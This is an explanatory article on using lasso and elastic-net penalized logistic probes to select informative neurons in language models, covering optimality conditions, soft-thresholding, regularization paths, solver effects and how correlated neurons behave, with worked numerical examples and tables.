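# Lasso and elastic-net probes for selecting informative neurons

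## What is a penalized probe, and why use one to choose neurons?

A penalized probe is a linear classifier that predicts a property of a text from a neural network's activations, trained with a penalty on the size of its weights. The property can be anything that someone can label, such as whether a word is a verb, whether a review is favourable, or whether the network's own answer to a question is wrong. Researchers use these probes to choose neurons in language models. With a suitable penalty, most of the weights fall to zero during training, and the neurons with nonzero weights form a short list of places where the network may represent the property. The usual penalties, the lasso and the elastic net, come from statistics, where researchers use them to select a few useful variables from many, such as a few genes from the thousands in a microarray study.

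### Neurons and activations

A language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a list of numbers called activations, and every layer computes a new list from the previous one. A neuron is one position in such a list, though researchers differ on which list they mean.

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, define a neuron as one dimension of the hidden state, the vector that one layer passes to the next. By this definition, BERT-base has 9,216 neurons, 768 in each of its 12 layers. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) searches all of them for ones that separate machine-written from human text. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, instead define a neuron as a unit inside a feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that processes each token separately.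 That layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce a vector the size of the hidden state. The neuron's activation is the output of the nonlinear function.

The choice between feed-forward units and hidden-state dimensions matters when looking for a property in a few neurons. The nonlinear function acts on each feed-forward unit separately, and Gurnee and colleagues argue that this makes single units more likely to be meaningful on their own. A transformer's hidden state has no such function applied to each dimension, so one could in principle rotate its axes, adjust the matrices that read from and write to it, and have the same network. On this argument, there is no reason to expect a property to line up with a few hidden-state dimensions, apart from quirks of the training process. The recurrent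 networks in the earlier neuron studies differ because they apply nonlinear functions to each dimension of their state.

### Logistic regression as a probe

A researcher trains a probe on a labelled dataset of activation vectors, each paired with the correct value of the property. Dalvi and colleagues ran translation and language models over 20,000 sentences, recorded the activations at every word, and took the labels from automatic taggers. The network stays frozen, so training changes only the probe's weights.

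Which neurons a probe selects depends heavily on the negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a probe for politicians. If the dataset contains only people's names, the probe cannot distinguish a neuron for politicians from one that responds to all political content. If the dataset contrasts politicians with random tokens, the probe may select a neuron for people in general.

The standard probe is logistic regression. For a property with two values, it multiplies each activation z by a weight w, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability:

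P(property present) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)))

For a property with several values, such as part of speech, each label l has its own weight vector, and the probe compares the labels' scores:

P(label l) = exp(w_l·z + b_l) / (sum over all labels m of exp(w_m·z + b_m))

A neuron then has one weight per label, so it can matter a great deal for adverbs and not at all for nouns. The prediction loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gives to the correct label. Training adjusts the weights to make the mean loss small.

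### Why the weights of an ordinary probe mislead

With thousands of neurons and no penalty, the size of a neuron's weight in this probe is not a safe guide to its importance. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, describe the intuition behind using weights this way, which is that a neuron with a larger absolute weight should contain more of the relevant information. Durrani and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, prefer linear probes because the weights can serve as a proxy for each neuron's importance.

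When neurons outnumber labelled examples, many different weight vectors will usually classify the training set perfectly. Unpenalized logistic regression then has no best solution, because doubling weights that already separate the classes lowers the loss further. The final weights therefore depend on where the optimizer started and when it stopped. More data helps, but unpenalized regression also has a more general problem, which Tibshirani (1996) describes in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*. Its estimates often have large variance, so a fresh sample can give quite different weights. Practically every weight is also non-zero, so the fit does not single out any subset of neurons.

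Ranking neurons by absolute weight is even less reliable when some neurons duplicate each other. If two neurons always have the same activation, only the sum of their weights affects the prediction. Weights of 3 and 0 therefore give the same predictions as weights of 103 and −100, but the second pair would put both neurons near the top of the ranking.

A large weight can even fall on a neuron that carries no information about the property. Suppose neuron A's activation is signal plus noise, and neuron B's is the same noise alone. The probe recovers the signal by computing A − B, so B gets a weight as large as A's. *Decoding Vigilance with NIRS*, a study that predicted reaction times from optical recordings of the brain, warns that a channel can get a large weight merely by helping to remove noise from other channels. Haufe and colleagues (2013) showed that reading a decoder's weights as a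 map can lead to wrong conclusions about where a signal comes from. Their remedy, which *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies, is to multiply the weight vector by the covariance matrix of the inputs. In the example, if the signal and noise are independent and have equal variance, A's weight stays at 1 and B's goes from −1 to 0.

### The penalties

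A penalized probe minimizes

mean prediction loss + λ1·(sum of |w|) + λ2·(sum of w²)

where λ1 and λ2, both zero or more, are the penalty strengths. The sums run over all neurons and, with several labels, over all labels too.

When λ2 is zero, this is the L1 penalty, or lasso (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), which Tibshirani introduced for linear regression in 1996. The lasso shrinks weights and sets some of them to exactly zero, because the slope of the penalty stays the same as a weight approaches zero. When λ1 is zero, it is the older L2 penalty, or ridge, which shrinks and stabilizes the weights but keeps all the neurons. A researcher can still rank neurons by their ridge weights, but the ranking has no natural cutoff.

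Using both terms gives the elastic net. Zou and Hastie (2005) introduced it in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* with gene data in mind. Such data often has thousands of genes but fewer than 100 samples, and genes in the same biological pathway can be highly correlated. The lasso tends to keep one gene from such a group and drop the rest, but Zou and Hastie wanted a method that would include the whole group.

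Some papers write the objective differently. Dalvi and colleagues sum the loss over examples instead of averaging it, so a given λ is a weaker penalty when there are more examples. The BERT study reports scikit-learn's setting C, for which a smaller value means a stronger penalty.

The scale of a neuron's activations also matters, because the penalty depends on the size of the weight, not on its effect. If the activations were ten times larger, a weight one-tenth the size would have the same effect and incur a tenth of the L1 penalty. Tibshirani therefore put all inputs on a common scale first, as did Zou and Hastie. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used features that a second network extracts from the activations. Their values spanned several orders of magnitude, so the paper divided each feature by its root-mean-square.

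A penalty gives the fit a finite solution and, if it includes an L1 term, a short list of neurons. It does not solve the noise problem, because Neuron B stays on the list as long as the accuracy it adds outweighs the penalty on its weight.

### The selected set and its size

The selected set is the neurons a method keeps, and k is the number of neurons in it. Some studies keep every neuron with a non-zero weight, while others rank the neurons by absolute weight and keep those above a cutoff. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) keeps every neuron with a non-zero weight. It fixes a target k, between 0.01% and 0.5% of all hidden-state dimensions, and adjusts the L1 penalty until the number of non-zero weights is within 5% of the target. It then trains a new probe with an L2 penalty on those neurons alone. This refit gives the selected neurons weights that the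 L1 penalty has not shrunk.

Adding the L1 term to the loss and running gradient descent produces weights near zero but not exactly zero, as *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* points out. A study that trains this way therefore needs a cut-off to decide which weights count as non-zero. That paper gets exact zeros by adding a step after each update that moves every weight a fixed distance towards zero, or to zero if it is closer than that.

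There are more than 10³³ ways to choose 10 neurons from BERT's 9,216, and Gurnee and colleagues note that finding the best subset of k neurons is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They do solve it exactly for small k, after a first filter has discarded most of the neurons. The L1 penalty replaces this search with a convex problem, in which every local minimum is also a global minimum, but the neurons it selects may not be the best set of their size.

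### The sentiment unit

The best-known early find, a sentiment neuron, was accidental. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then froze it and trained logistic regression on its final state to classify the sentiment of other texts, using an L1 penalty because it did better than L2 when labels were scarce. The probe reached 91.8% accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, against a previous best of 90.2%. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the team looked closer because the L1 probe "used surprisingly few of the learned units".

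Radford and colleagues found one unit, here a dimension of the recurrent state, whose values formed two separate humps for positive and negative reviews. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units. They took the small gap to suggest that this unit held almost all the network's information about sentiment.

That does not follow. Donnelly and Roegiest tested it in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* by retraining the probe on the released network with the sentiment unit removed. MR and CR in the table are two more sets of short reviews.

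| Inputs to the probe (accuracy, %) | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment unit barely reduces accuracy, and on SST accuracy even rises slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 100 units at random, a thousand times, and the resulting probes were usually more accurate on SST than the sentiment unit. A hundred units have an advantage over one, so it is still remarkable that the single unit comes close, but sentiment information is clearly present elsewhere in the network too.

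Dalvi and colleagues brought the elastic net to this kind of work. They expected a network to contain both single neurons devoted to a property and groups of neurons that share one, and wanted a penalty that would find both. Their method, linguistic correlation analysis, ranks neurons by the absolute weights of an elastic-net probe.

### Three aims

The dispute over the sentiment unit is partly about the purpose of selecting neurons. A researcher may want to predict the property from few inputs, find every neuron that carries information about it, or find the neurons the network uses. Success at one goal is only weak evidence of success at the others.

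The L1 objective favors probes that predict from few inputs, and such probes can work well. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, use fewer than one in a thousand of a language model's feed-forward neurons to predict whether its answer is a hallucination, a plausible but false statement. For Mistral-7B on trivia questions, their probe is right 78.4% of the time, compared with 61.7% for a probe on the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

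The L1 term works against finding every neuron that carries the property, because once the probe has enough information, using another informative neuron increases the penalty and adds little accuracy. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) repeated the hallucination work on a smaller model and found that 19 of 22 selected neurons correlated strongly with other candidates. The neurons a probe leaves out can hold considerable information. When Dalvi and colleagues retrained a part-of-speech probe on only the top-ranked tenth of a translation model's neurons, it scored 89.1%, and on the bottom-ranked tenth it still scored 80.6%.

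A retrained probe can learn the task from its own training data, so such figures do not prove that every neuron encodes some grammar. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) found that 100 random BERT neurons gave 92% accuracy on parts of speech, compared with 96% for 100 neurons chosen by a lasso probe. They attribute the random neurons' score to the probe's capacity to memorize. They also argue that different sets of neurons can carry the same concept, so there is no single correct answer for checking a method.

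Finding the neurons that the network uses requires changing activations and observing its output, because the probe's objective doesn't include what later layers do with the activations. Radford and colleagues held the sentiment unit at a positive or a negative value while the network wrote reviews, and the reviews mostly had the matching sentiment. This is better evidence that the network uses the unit than any accuracy figure, though it doesn't show how much the other units contribute when the network runs normally. Dalvi and colleagues set neurons in a translation model to zero, starting with those that best predicted part of speech. Translation quality fell, but less than when they started with neurons that recurred across independently trained models, a ranking that uses no grammatical labels.

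*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe et al.) makes a similar distinction in medicine. A surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue has to know where a function originates, whereas a brain–computer interface that lets a paralysed patient communicate can use any signal that can be decoded reliably, wherever it comes from.

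## How does an L1 penalty decide how many neurons remain?

An L1 penalty leaves a neuron at zero weight when the neuron's correlation with the probe's remaining error is at most λ1 in size, so raising λ1 keeps fewer neurons. Counting the neurons whose correlation with the label exceeds λ1 in size gives the number that remain, k, only when the neurons are uncorrelated with each other. Otherwise, a neuron's correlation with the remaining error depends on which other neurons have weight.

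### The condition for a zero weight

Take a logistic probe for a property with two values. Each example has a label y, which is 1 or 0, and the probe gives it a probability p, so the error is y − p. For neuron j, with activation z_j, let

g_j = mean over all examples of z_j·(y − p)

If the neurons are standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, g_j is the error's standard deviation times the neuron's correlation with the error. Lasso papers often just call g_j the correlation.

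Suppose w_j is zero and training moves it to a small value ε with the same sign as g_j. The mean loss falls by about |ε|·|g_j|, and the penalty rises by |ε|·λ1. The move reduces their sum only if |g_j| is larger than λ1, so otherwise the weight stays at exactly zero. An L2 penalty has no such threshold, because a small move raises it by only λ2·ε², which is negligible compared with the fall in loss.

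For a neuron whose weight is not zero, the gain and the cost of a further small move must cancel. So g_j equals λ1 if the weight is positive and −λ1 if it is negative. All the selected neurons therefore have the same correlation with the error, up to sign. Ryan Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, shows that a set of weights minimizes the objective if and only if every weight meets these conditions, for logistic loss as well as squared loss. (Robert Tibshirani introduced the lasso.)

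Because the condition concerns the error rather than the label, a neuron that predicts the label well can get zero weight if other neurons already explain the same part of the label. A neuron uncorrelated with the label can also get nonzero weight. In the earlier example, neuron A was signal plus noise, and neuron B was the same noise alone, so B is uncorrelated with the label. But once A has weight, its noise is part of the error, and B correlates with that noise. With standardized neurons and half the mean squared error as the loss, B is selected when λ1 falls below about 0.29.

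### Soft-thresholding

When the neurons are uncorrelated, the weights have an exact formula. Let the loss be ½·|y − Xw|², half the sum of squared errors, where X has one row per example and one column per neuron. Center the labels y, and scale each column x_j to mean 0 and length 1. Let c_j be the inner product x_j·y, which is proportional to the neuron's correlation with the label. Expanding the square gives

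½·|y − Xw|² = ½·|y|² − (sum of c_j·w_j) + ½·(sum of w_j²)

The cross terms between neurons vanish because the columns are uncorrelated, so each weight is a separate problem: minimize −c_j·w_j + ½·w_j² + λ1·|w_j|. For a positive weight, setting the derivative to zero gives w_j = c_j − λ1, which is positive only if c_j is larger than λ1. Negative weights work the same way, so

w_j = sign(c_j)·max(|c_j| − λ1, 0)

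Statisticians call this soft-thresholding. Every weight moves towards zero by λ1, and any weight that would cross zero stops at zero. Zou and Hastie's version of the formula has λ1/2 instead of λ1 because their loss omits the factor of ½.

Suppose five neurons have correlations of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 with the label, in the loose sense of inner products c_j. (They can't all be correlations in the strict sense, because the squared correlations of uncorrelated neurons with one label never sum to more than 1, and these squares sum to 1.16. The label vector just has to be a little longer than 1.)

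| λ1 | Weights of the five neurons | k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5, 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 | 3 |
| 0.07 | 0.83, 0.43, 0.23, 0.03, 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 | 5 |

Here k is the number of correlations above λ1. Lowering λ1 from 0.4 to 0.2 adds one neuron, but it could add thousands in a network where that many neurons have correlations between 0.2 and 0.4. The same λ1 can therefore give very different values of k for different properties.

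### The largest useful penalty

The probe selects no neurons when the penalty is above a certain strength. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010) call this strength λmax in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*. It equals the largest |g_j| when all the weights are zero, because at that penalty even the best neuron only just reaches the threshold. In the five-neuron example, λmax is 0.9.

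For a logistic probe with all weights at zero, only the constant b remains. It has no penalty, so the probe gives every example the same probability, the share of positive examples. If the classes are balanced, that probability is ½ and every error is +½ or −½. The errors have a standard deviation of ½, so for standardized neurons g_j is half the neuron's correlation with the label, and

λmax = ½·(largest absolute correlation between a neuron and the label)

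If the best neuron has a correlation of 0.6, the probe selects no neurons when λ1 is 0.3 or more. Correlations cannot exceed 1, so a λ1 above 0.5 selects no neurons in any network.

With unbalanced classes, the factor ½ becomes √(π(1 − π)), where π is the share of positive examples. This is 0.3 when 10% are positive and about 0.1 when 1% are. The same factor applies to each label of a probe with several labels. To get its first non-zero weight, a neuron must correlate about five times as strongly with a part of speech that covers 1% of the words as with one that covers half of them. Using a single λ1 for all labels therefore tends to give rare labels fewer neurons, even if the network represents them just as clearly.

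### The regularization path

The regularization path is the sequence of solutions as λ1 falls from λmax towards zero. Friedman and colleagues compute it in their R package glmnet at 100 values of λ1, evenly spaced on a log scale, typically down to a thousandth of λmax. Each fit starts from the previous solution, which is usually close to the new one. In some of their examples, computing the whole path down to a small λ1 was faster than solving for that value alone.

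With squared loss, the weights move in straight lines between the points where the selected set changes. Efron, Hastie and colleagues (2004), in *Least Angle Regression*, used this to compute the whole path exactly. In Ryan Tibshirani's version, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with all weights at zero and λ1 above λmax.
2. Lower λ1, moving the selected neurons' weights in a straight line that keeps all their correlations with the error at λ1 in size.
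3. Find the next λ1 at which an outside neuron's correlation reaches the threshold, and the next at which a selected neuron's weight reaches zero.
4. Stop at whichever comes first, add or remove that neuron, and repeat from step 2 with the new set.

A logistic probe's coefficient paths are curved, as Hastie, Taylor and colleagues (2007) point out in *Forward stagewise regression and the monotone lasso*, so software usually fits the probe on a grid of λ1 values instead. Neurons still enter and leave under the same conditions.

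### Why a neuron can leave again

When neurons are uncorrelated, the number that remain, k, never falls as λ1 decreases, because each neuron enters once λ1 drops below its correlation with the target and then stays. With correlated neurons, k can fall, because a neuron that enters later can make an earlier one redundant and cause it to drop out.

Consider three neurons, with the same loss and scaling as before. B and C are uncorrelated, and each carries a different part of the property. A responds to a mixture of the two, so it has a correlation of 0.6 with each. The inner products with the label are 1.15 for A and 1 for B and C. Solving the optimality conditions gives this path:

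| λ1 | Selected neurons | k |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 or more | none | 0 |
| 0.775 to 1.15 | A | 1 |
| 0.25 to 0.775 | A, B, C | 3 |
| 0.023 to 0.25 | B, C | 2 |
| below 0.023 | A (with a negative weight), B, C | 3 |

Under a strong penalty, A is the best choice, because one weight on A does part of what would take two weights on B and C. As the penalty weakens, B and C predict the label better than A, which is a mixture of them, and A's weight shrinks until it reaches zero at λ1 = 0.25. The weight can't then become negative, because A's correlation with the error is still +λ1 and a negative weight requires −λ1. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) calls this the sign restriction. It is why the lasso drops variables while plain least angle regression only adds them.

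A dropped neuron can return only when its correlation with the error reaches λ1 in absolute value again, as *Improved variable selection with Forward-Lasso adaptive shrinkage* (2011) explains. In the example, A returns at 0.023, when its correlation reaches −λ1.

Hastie and colleagues give an exact condition under which no weight reverses direction as the penalty changes. For every subset of the neurons, each diagonal entry in the inverse of the subset's correlation matrix must be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Uncorrelated neurons meet this condition, but A, B and C don't, because the diagonal entry in A's row is 3.6 and the absolute values of the other two entries sum to 4.3.

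How often the lasso drops neurons depends on the data. *When Is the First Spurious Variable Selected by Sequential Regression Procedures?* (2017) proves that, under its assumptions, the lasso is very unlikely to drop anything before it selects its first noise variable. This suggests that drops are rare among very small sets near the start of the path, though a language model's neurons may not satisfy the assumptions. At the other extreme, Ryan Tibshirani cites a proof by Mairal and Yu that some data sets with p inputs have paths of (3^p + 1)/2 steps, which is 29,525 for ten inputs. According to Hastie and colleagues, the number of steps is usually close to p.

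A weak penalty may not keep every neuron that a strong one keeps, so the "top 10 neurons" from one lasso fit may not all be among the "top 50 neurons" from another. More than one range of λ1 can also give the same target k. In the example, k is 3 when λ1 is between 0.25 and 0.775 and also when it is below 0.023, but A's weight has opposite signs in the two ranges.

### The limit set by the number of examples

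With n examples and more than n neurons, the lasso can select at most n neurons. Each selected neuron's correlation with the error must be exactly +λ1 or −λ1, which gives one equation in the n errors. More than n such equations generally have no common solution.

Ryan Tibshirani proves that if the inputs come from a continuous probability distribution, the solution is unique with probability one and has no more non-zero weights than the number of training examples or the number of neurons, whichever is smaller. His proof also covers logistic loss. Exact duplicates violate the condition, and the probe can then split one neuron's weight among its copies, exceeding the limit without changing its predictions. Activations that are exactly zero on many inputs, such as those of feed-forward neurons with a ReLU function, also violate it, since a continuous distribution would almost never produce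 the same value twice. In both cases, some solution within the limit still exists, but a solver may return a different one.

Friedman and colleagues illustrate the limit with a leukemia data set of 72 patients and 3,571 genes. A lasso classifier can use at most 72 of the genes, while a ridge classifier uses all of them. Likewise, a probe on BERT-base's 9,216 hidden-state dimensions with 500 labelled examples can select at most 500 dimensions, even if the network spreads the property over thousands. The limit can matter for properties that are expensive to label, but it does not matter for Dalvi and colleagues' probes, which were trained on every word of 20,000 sentences.

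### Shrinkage and the refit

The penalty that removes weak neurons also shrinks the weights of the strong ones. In the five-neuron example at λ1 = 0.2, the strongest neuron's weight falls from 0.9 to 0.7, a loss of 22%, while the third neuron's falls from 0.3 to 0.1, a loss of 67%. The three remaining neurons keep their order, but the strongest one's share of their total weight rises from 53% to 64%.

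Shrinkage also affects k when a researcher picks λ1 to maximize accuracy. Accurate prediction requires keeping the strong neurons close to full weight, and therefore a small λ1. But a small λ1 also lowers the threshold for neurons that correlate with the label only by chance. Suppose a probe is trained on 1,000 balanced examples and 9,216 neurons, none of which carries the property. The neurons' sample correlations with the label still vary around zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. At λ1 = 0.05, a neuron needs a correlation of 0.1 to pass the threshold when all weights are zero, and about 15 neurons would pass by chance. At λ1 = 0.025, about 1,000 would pass.

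Simulations partly support this. In slides for a talk on the elastic net, Zou and Hastie report how many variables the lasso kept when they knew which ones had true effects. It kept 5 of 8 variables when 3 had effects, and 24 of 40 when 20 had effects. But it kept only 6 of 8 when all 8 had small effects, and only 11 of 40 when 15 had effects and formed three groups of highly correlated variables. So a probe tuned for prediction tends to keep extra neurons when few matter, and can miss many when the important ones are highly correlated. The slides give only totals, so the 24 variables kept may not include all 20 that had effects.

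Refitting the selected neurons without a penalty removes the shrinkage, so λ1 only determines which neurons remain. In the five-neuron example, refitting the neurons selected at λ1 = 0.2 restores their weights to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. Current versions of glmnet also offer the relaxed lasso, which mixes the shrunken weights with the refitted ones. *Elastic Net Regularization Paths for All Generalized Linear Models* describes this method.

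With a refit, λ1 can be large enough to give a short list without badly weakening the final probe. But the refit doesn't correct a wrong choice of neurons. A neuron selected by chance stays in the probe, and its weight grows.

The refit also makes the probe more prone to overfitting. Zou and Hastie note that, for squared loss, the number of non-zero weights is an unbiased estimate of the lasso's degrees of freedom, a measure of how closely a model can adapt to its training data. The count works as an estimate because shrinkage offsets the extra adaptation that comes from searching thousands of neurons for the best k instead of fixing k neurons in advance. An unpenalized refit removes the shrinkage but keeps the neurons the search selected, so its accuracy on the training examples is too optimistic, and a fair estimate requires fresh examples.

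### Solvers and exact zeros

The optimality condition describes the exact minimum of the objective, but whether a trained probe has weights that are exactly zero depends on the optimization algorithm.

Coordinate descent, which Friedman and colleagues use, updates one weight at a time. With squared loss and standardized neurons, it computes the error left after predicting with all the other neurons, takes the mean product of that error and neuron j's activation, and soft-thresholds the result to get the new w_j. It cycles through the neurons until the weights stop changing. This works even when neurons are correlated, because each update accounts for the other neurons' current weights. For logistic loss, the algorithm repeatedly replaces the loss with a quadratic approximation and applies the same procedure. The weights of dropped neurons are exactly zero because soft-thresholding returns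 zero rather than a small number.

Proximal gradient descent updates all the weights together. It takes an ordinary gradient step on the prediction loss, with learning rate η, and then soft-thresholds every weight:

w ← sign(w)·max(|w| − η·λ1, 0)

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* gets exact zeros this way. With the paper's settings of η = 0.03 and λ1 = 0.1, each step moves every weight 0.003 towards zero.

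Adding the L1 term to the loss gives no exact zeros because the gradient of the penalty is +λ1 for a positive weight and −λ1 for a negative one, however close to zero the weight is. With the same settings, each step moves a useless weight by 0.003, so a weight of 0.001 goes to −0.002, then back to 0.001, and keeps alternating between the two.

Adam, the most common optimizer for neural networks, can make this worse. The text-detection paper used stochastic gradient descent with momentum because sparsity in preliminary experiments with Adam "plateaued at a high floor" whatever the value of λ1. The paper gives neither figures nor an explanation, but Adam's design suggests one. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its size. If a weight's gradient comes mostly from the penalty, multiplying λ1 by ten multiplies both the gradient and the average by ten, which leaves the step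 unchanged. If the penalty is instead applied by soft-thresholding after the Adam step, a neuron with a tiny, noisy gradient still gets steps of roughly the full learning rate, which can easily exceed the threshold of η·λ1.

Momentum also changes the effect of λ1. With the paper's momentum of 0.9, a steady gradient eventually moves a weight ten times as far per step as it would without momentum, at least in PyTorch's default version. Momentum doesn't enlarge the soft-thresholding step, so the two balance when the gradient is a tenth of λ1, and a nominal penalty of 0.1 acts like 0.01 in the objective. This would explain why the paper's search could include λ1 = 1, even though an exact fit on features scaled the same way would keep no neurons at any λ1 above 0.5. Values of λ1 may therefore not be comparable between studies that use different solvers, and it is safer to compare the resulting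 k.

Two correct solvers can keep different variables if the minimum is not unique. In Ryan Tibshirani's example with 5 observations and 10 variables, one algorithm kept variables 1 to 4 and another kept only 1 to 3. Both solutions make the same predictions and have the same total absolute weight.

The optimality condition can be used to check a finished probe. |g_j| should be at most λ1 for every neuron with zero weight and equal to λ1 for every selected neuron, apart from rounding. Larger differences mean that training stopped too soon or that the solver minimized a different objective from the one stated.

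## Why does an L1 probe keep one of several correlated neurons?

When two neurons are strongly correlated, giving weight to one removes most of the error that the other could have explained. The second neuron's correlation with the remaining error often drops below λ1, so its weight stays at zero. Which neuron gets the weight can depend on a tiny difference in the data or, if the neurons are identical, on the software.

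As in the soft-thresholding formula, the loss in the examples below is half the sum of squared errors. Each neuron's activations are also scaled the same way, to mean 0 and length 1, so the inner product of two neurons' activations is their correlation.

### Identical neurons

Suppose two neurons have the same activation on every example, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with the label. The predictions depend only on w₁ + w₂, and so does the L1 penalty if neither weight is negative. Soft-thresholding at λ1 = 0.2 therefore determines only the total weight, which is 0.7. Any split of 0.7 into two non-negative weights is equally good, including (0.7, 0), (0.35, 0.35) and (0, 0.7). Zou and Hastie prove this for identical inputs in general.

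The penalty does rule out weights of opposite sign for duplicate neurons. The pair (1, −0.3) gives the same predictions as (0.7, 0), but its absolute weights sum to 1.3 instead of 0.7. An L1 probe therefore never assigns weights like 103 and −100 to duplicates, as an unpenalized probe can. Ryan Tibshirani proves more generally that, for the same data and λ1, no neuron has a positive weight in one lasso solution and a negative weight in another.

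How the weight is split between the two neurons depends on the solver. Coordinate descent, starting from zero, gives the first neuron a weight of 0.7. The remaining error then has an inner product of 0.2 with both neurons, which equals the threshold, so the second neuron stays at zero. Listing the neurons in the opposite order reverses the result. Proximal gradient descent computes the same gradient for both neurons at every step and ends at (0.35, 0.35). Tibshirani's path algorithm also returns the even split, because it picks the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Adding an L2 term to the objective would make an even split the only solution.

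Tibshirani also shows how to find which neurons a tie affects. Linear programming gives the smallest and largest weight each neuron can have across all solutions. Here both neurons' weights range from 0 to 0.7, so the probe can drop either one. A neuron whose range excludes zero is in every solution.

### Nearly identical neurons

Now suppose the two neurons have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, and correlations of 0.90 and 0.86 with the label. At λ1 = 0.2, the lasso returns (0.7, 0), and the optimality condition confirms it:

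- Neuron 1's correlation with the error is 0.90 − 0.7 = 0.2, which equals λ1, as it must for a positive weight.
- Neuron 2's is 0.86 − 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.195, which is below λ1, so its weight is zero.

Neuron 2 would have a weight of 0.66 if it were the only neuron in the probe. If the two label correlations swap in a new sample of text, the lasso returns (0, 0.7) instead.

The solution here is unique, as it almost always is when activations vary continuously, so every correct solver keeps the same neuron for a given data set and λ1. The choice is still arbitrary in the sense that a slightly different data set can lead the probe to keep the other neuron, whereas between duplicates the choice is arbitrary even on the same data.

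The optimality conditions also show how small the difference can be. Let r be the correlation between the neurons, and let c₁ and c₂ be their correlations with the label, with c₁ the larger. When both weights are positive, subtracting one condition from the other gives

w₁ − w₂ = (c₁ − c₂) / (1 − r)

With r = 0.95, the difference between the weights is 20 times the difference between the label correlations. Zou and Hastie also use the case of two inputs to show that the lasso's weights need not become similar as the correlation approaches 1. Neuron 2 gets a positive weight only if

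c₁ − c₂ < (1 − r)·(c₁ − λ1)

In the example, the gap of 0.04 is larger than the right-hand side, 0.035, so the lasso drops neuron 2. If both neurons had a label correlation of 0.88, it would keep both, with weights of about 0.35 each. The lasso therefore tends to keep only one neuron, and this tendency gets stronger as the neurons become more alike or the penalty increases.

Sampling noise alone can create a large enough gap. Suppose two neurons each have a true correlation of 0.3 with the label, and a researcher fits the lasso to 1,000 examples with λ1 = 0.1. The table assumes normally distributed data and uses a large-sample approximation.

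| Correlation between the neurons | Gap above which the lasso keeps only one | Standard deviation of the gap from sampling | Samples in which it keeps only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.019 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 29% |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 64% |
| 0.999 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 88% |

As the correlation r between two neurons approaches 1, the gap that sampling noise creates between them shrinks in proportion to √(1 − r), but the largest gap at which the lasso keeps both shrinks faster, in proportion to 1 − r. When the lasso keeps only one of two equally good neurons, it is equally likely to keep either.

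More data makes the choice more stable, but the neuron left out may still be almost as good. With 100,000 examples, the lasso would nearly always keep both neurons in the 0.99 row. Real neurons rarely have exactly equal label correlations, though. If one had a correlation of 0.30 and the other 0.29, the lasso would drop the weaker one in almost every sample of that size. Refitting on new samples would then keep selecting the same neuron and would not reveal that another is nearly as informative.

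Near-duplicates can also lower the measured overlap between selected sets. Suppose a network has ten groups of five near-duplicates, and each probe keeps one neuron from every group, effectively at random. Two such probes would share two of their ten neurons on average. Their Jaccard overlap, the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set, would be about 0.11, even though both probes cover all ten groups.

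### When the lasso keeps an irrelevant neuron

Correlation can also make the lasso keep a neuron that adds no information. Suppose the label is the sum of two uncorrelated neurons, B and C, plus noise. A third neuron, A, has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them but carries no information about the label beyond what B and C provide.

Suppose the lasso kept only B and C. Each would have an inner product of λ1 with the error. A equals 0.6·B + 0.6·C plus a remainder unrelated to the error, so its inner product would be 0.6·λ1 + 0.6·λ1 = 1.2·λ1. That is above the threshold, so A cannot have zero weight. Solving the conditions gives the whole path:

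| λ1 | Weight of A | Weight of B and of C |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 or more | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 to 1.2 | 1.2 − λ1 | 0 |
| below 0.7 | 0.71·λ1 | 1 − 1.43·λ1 |

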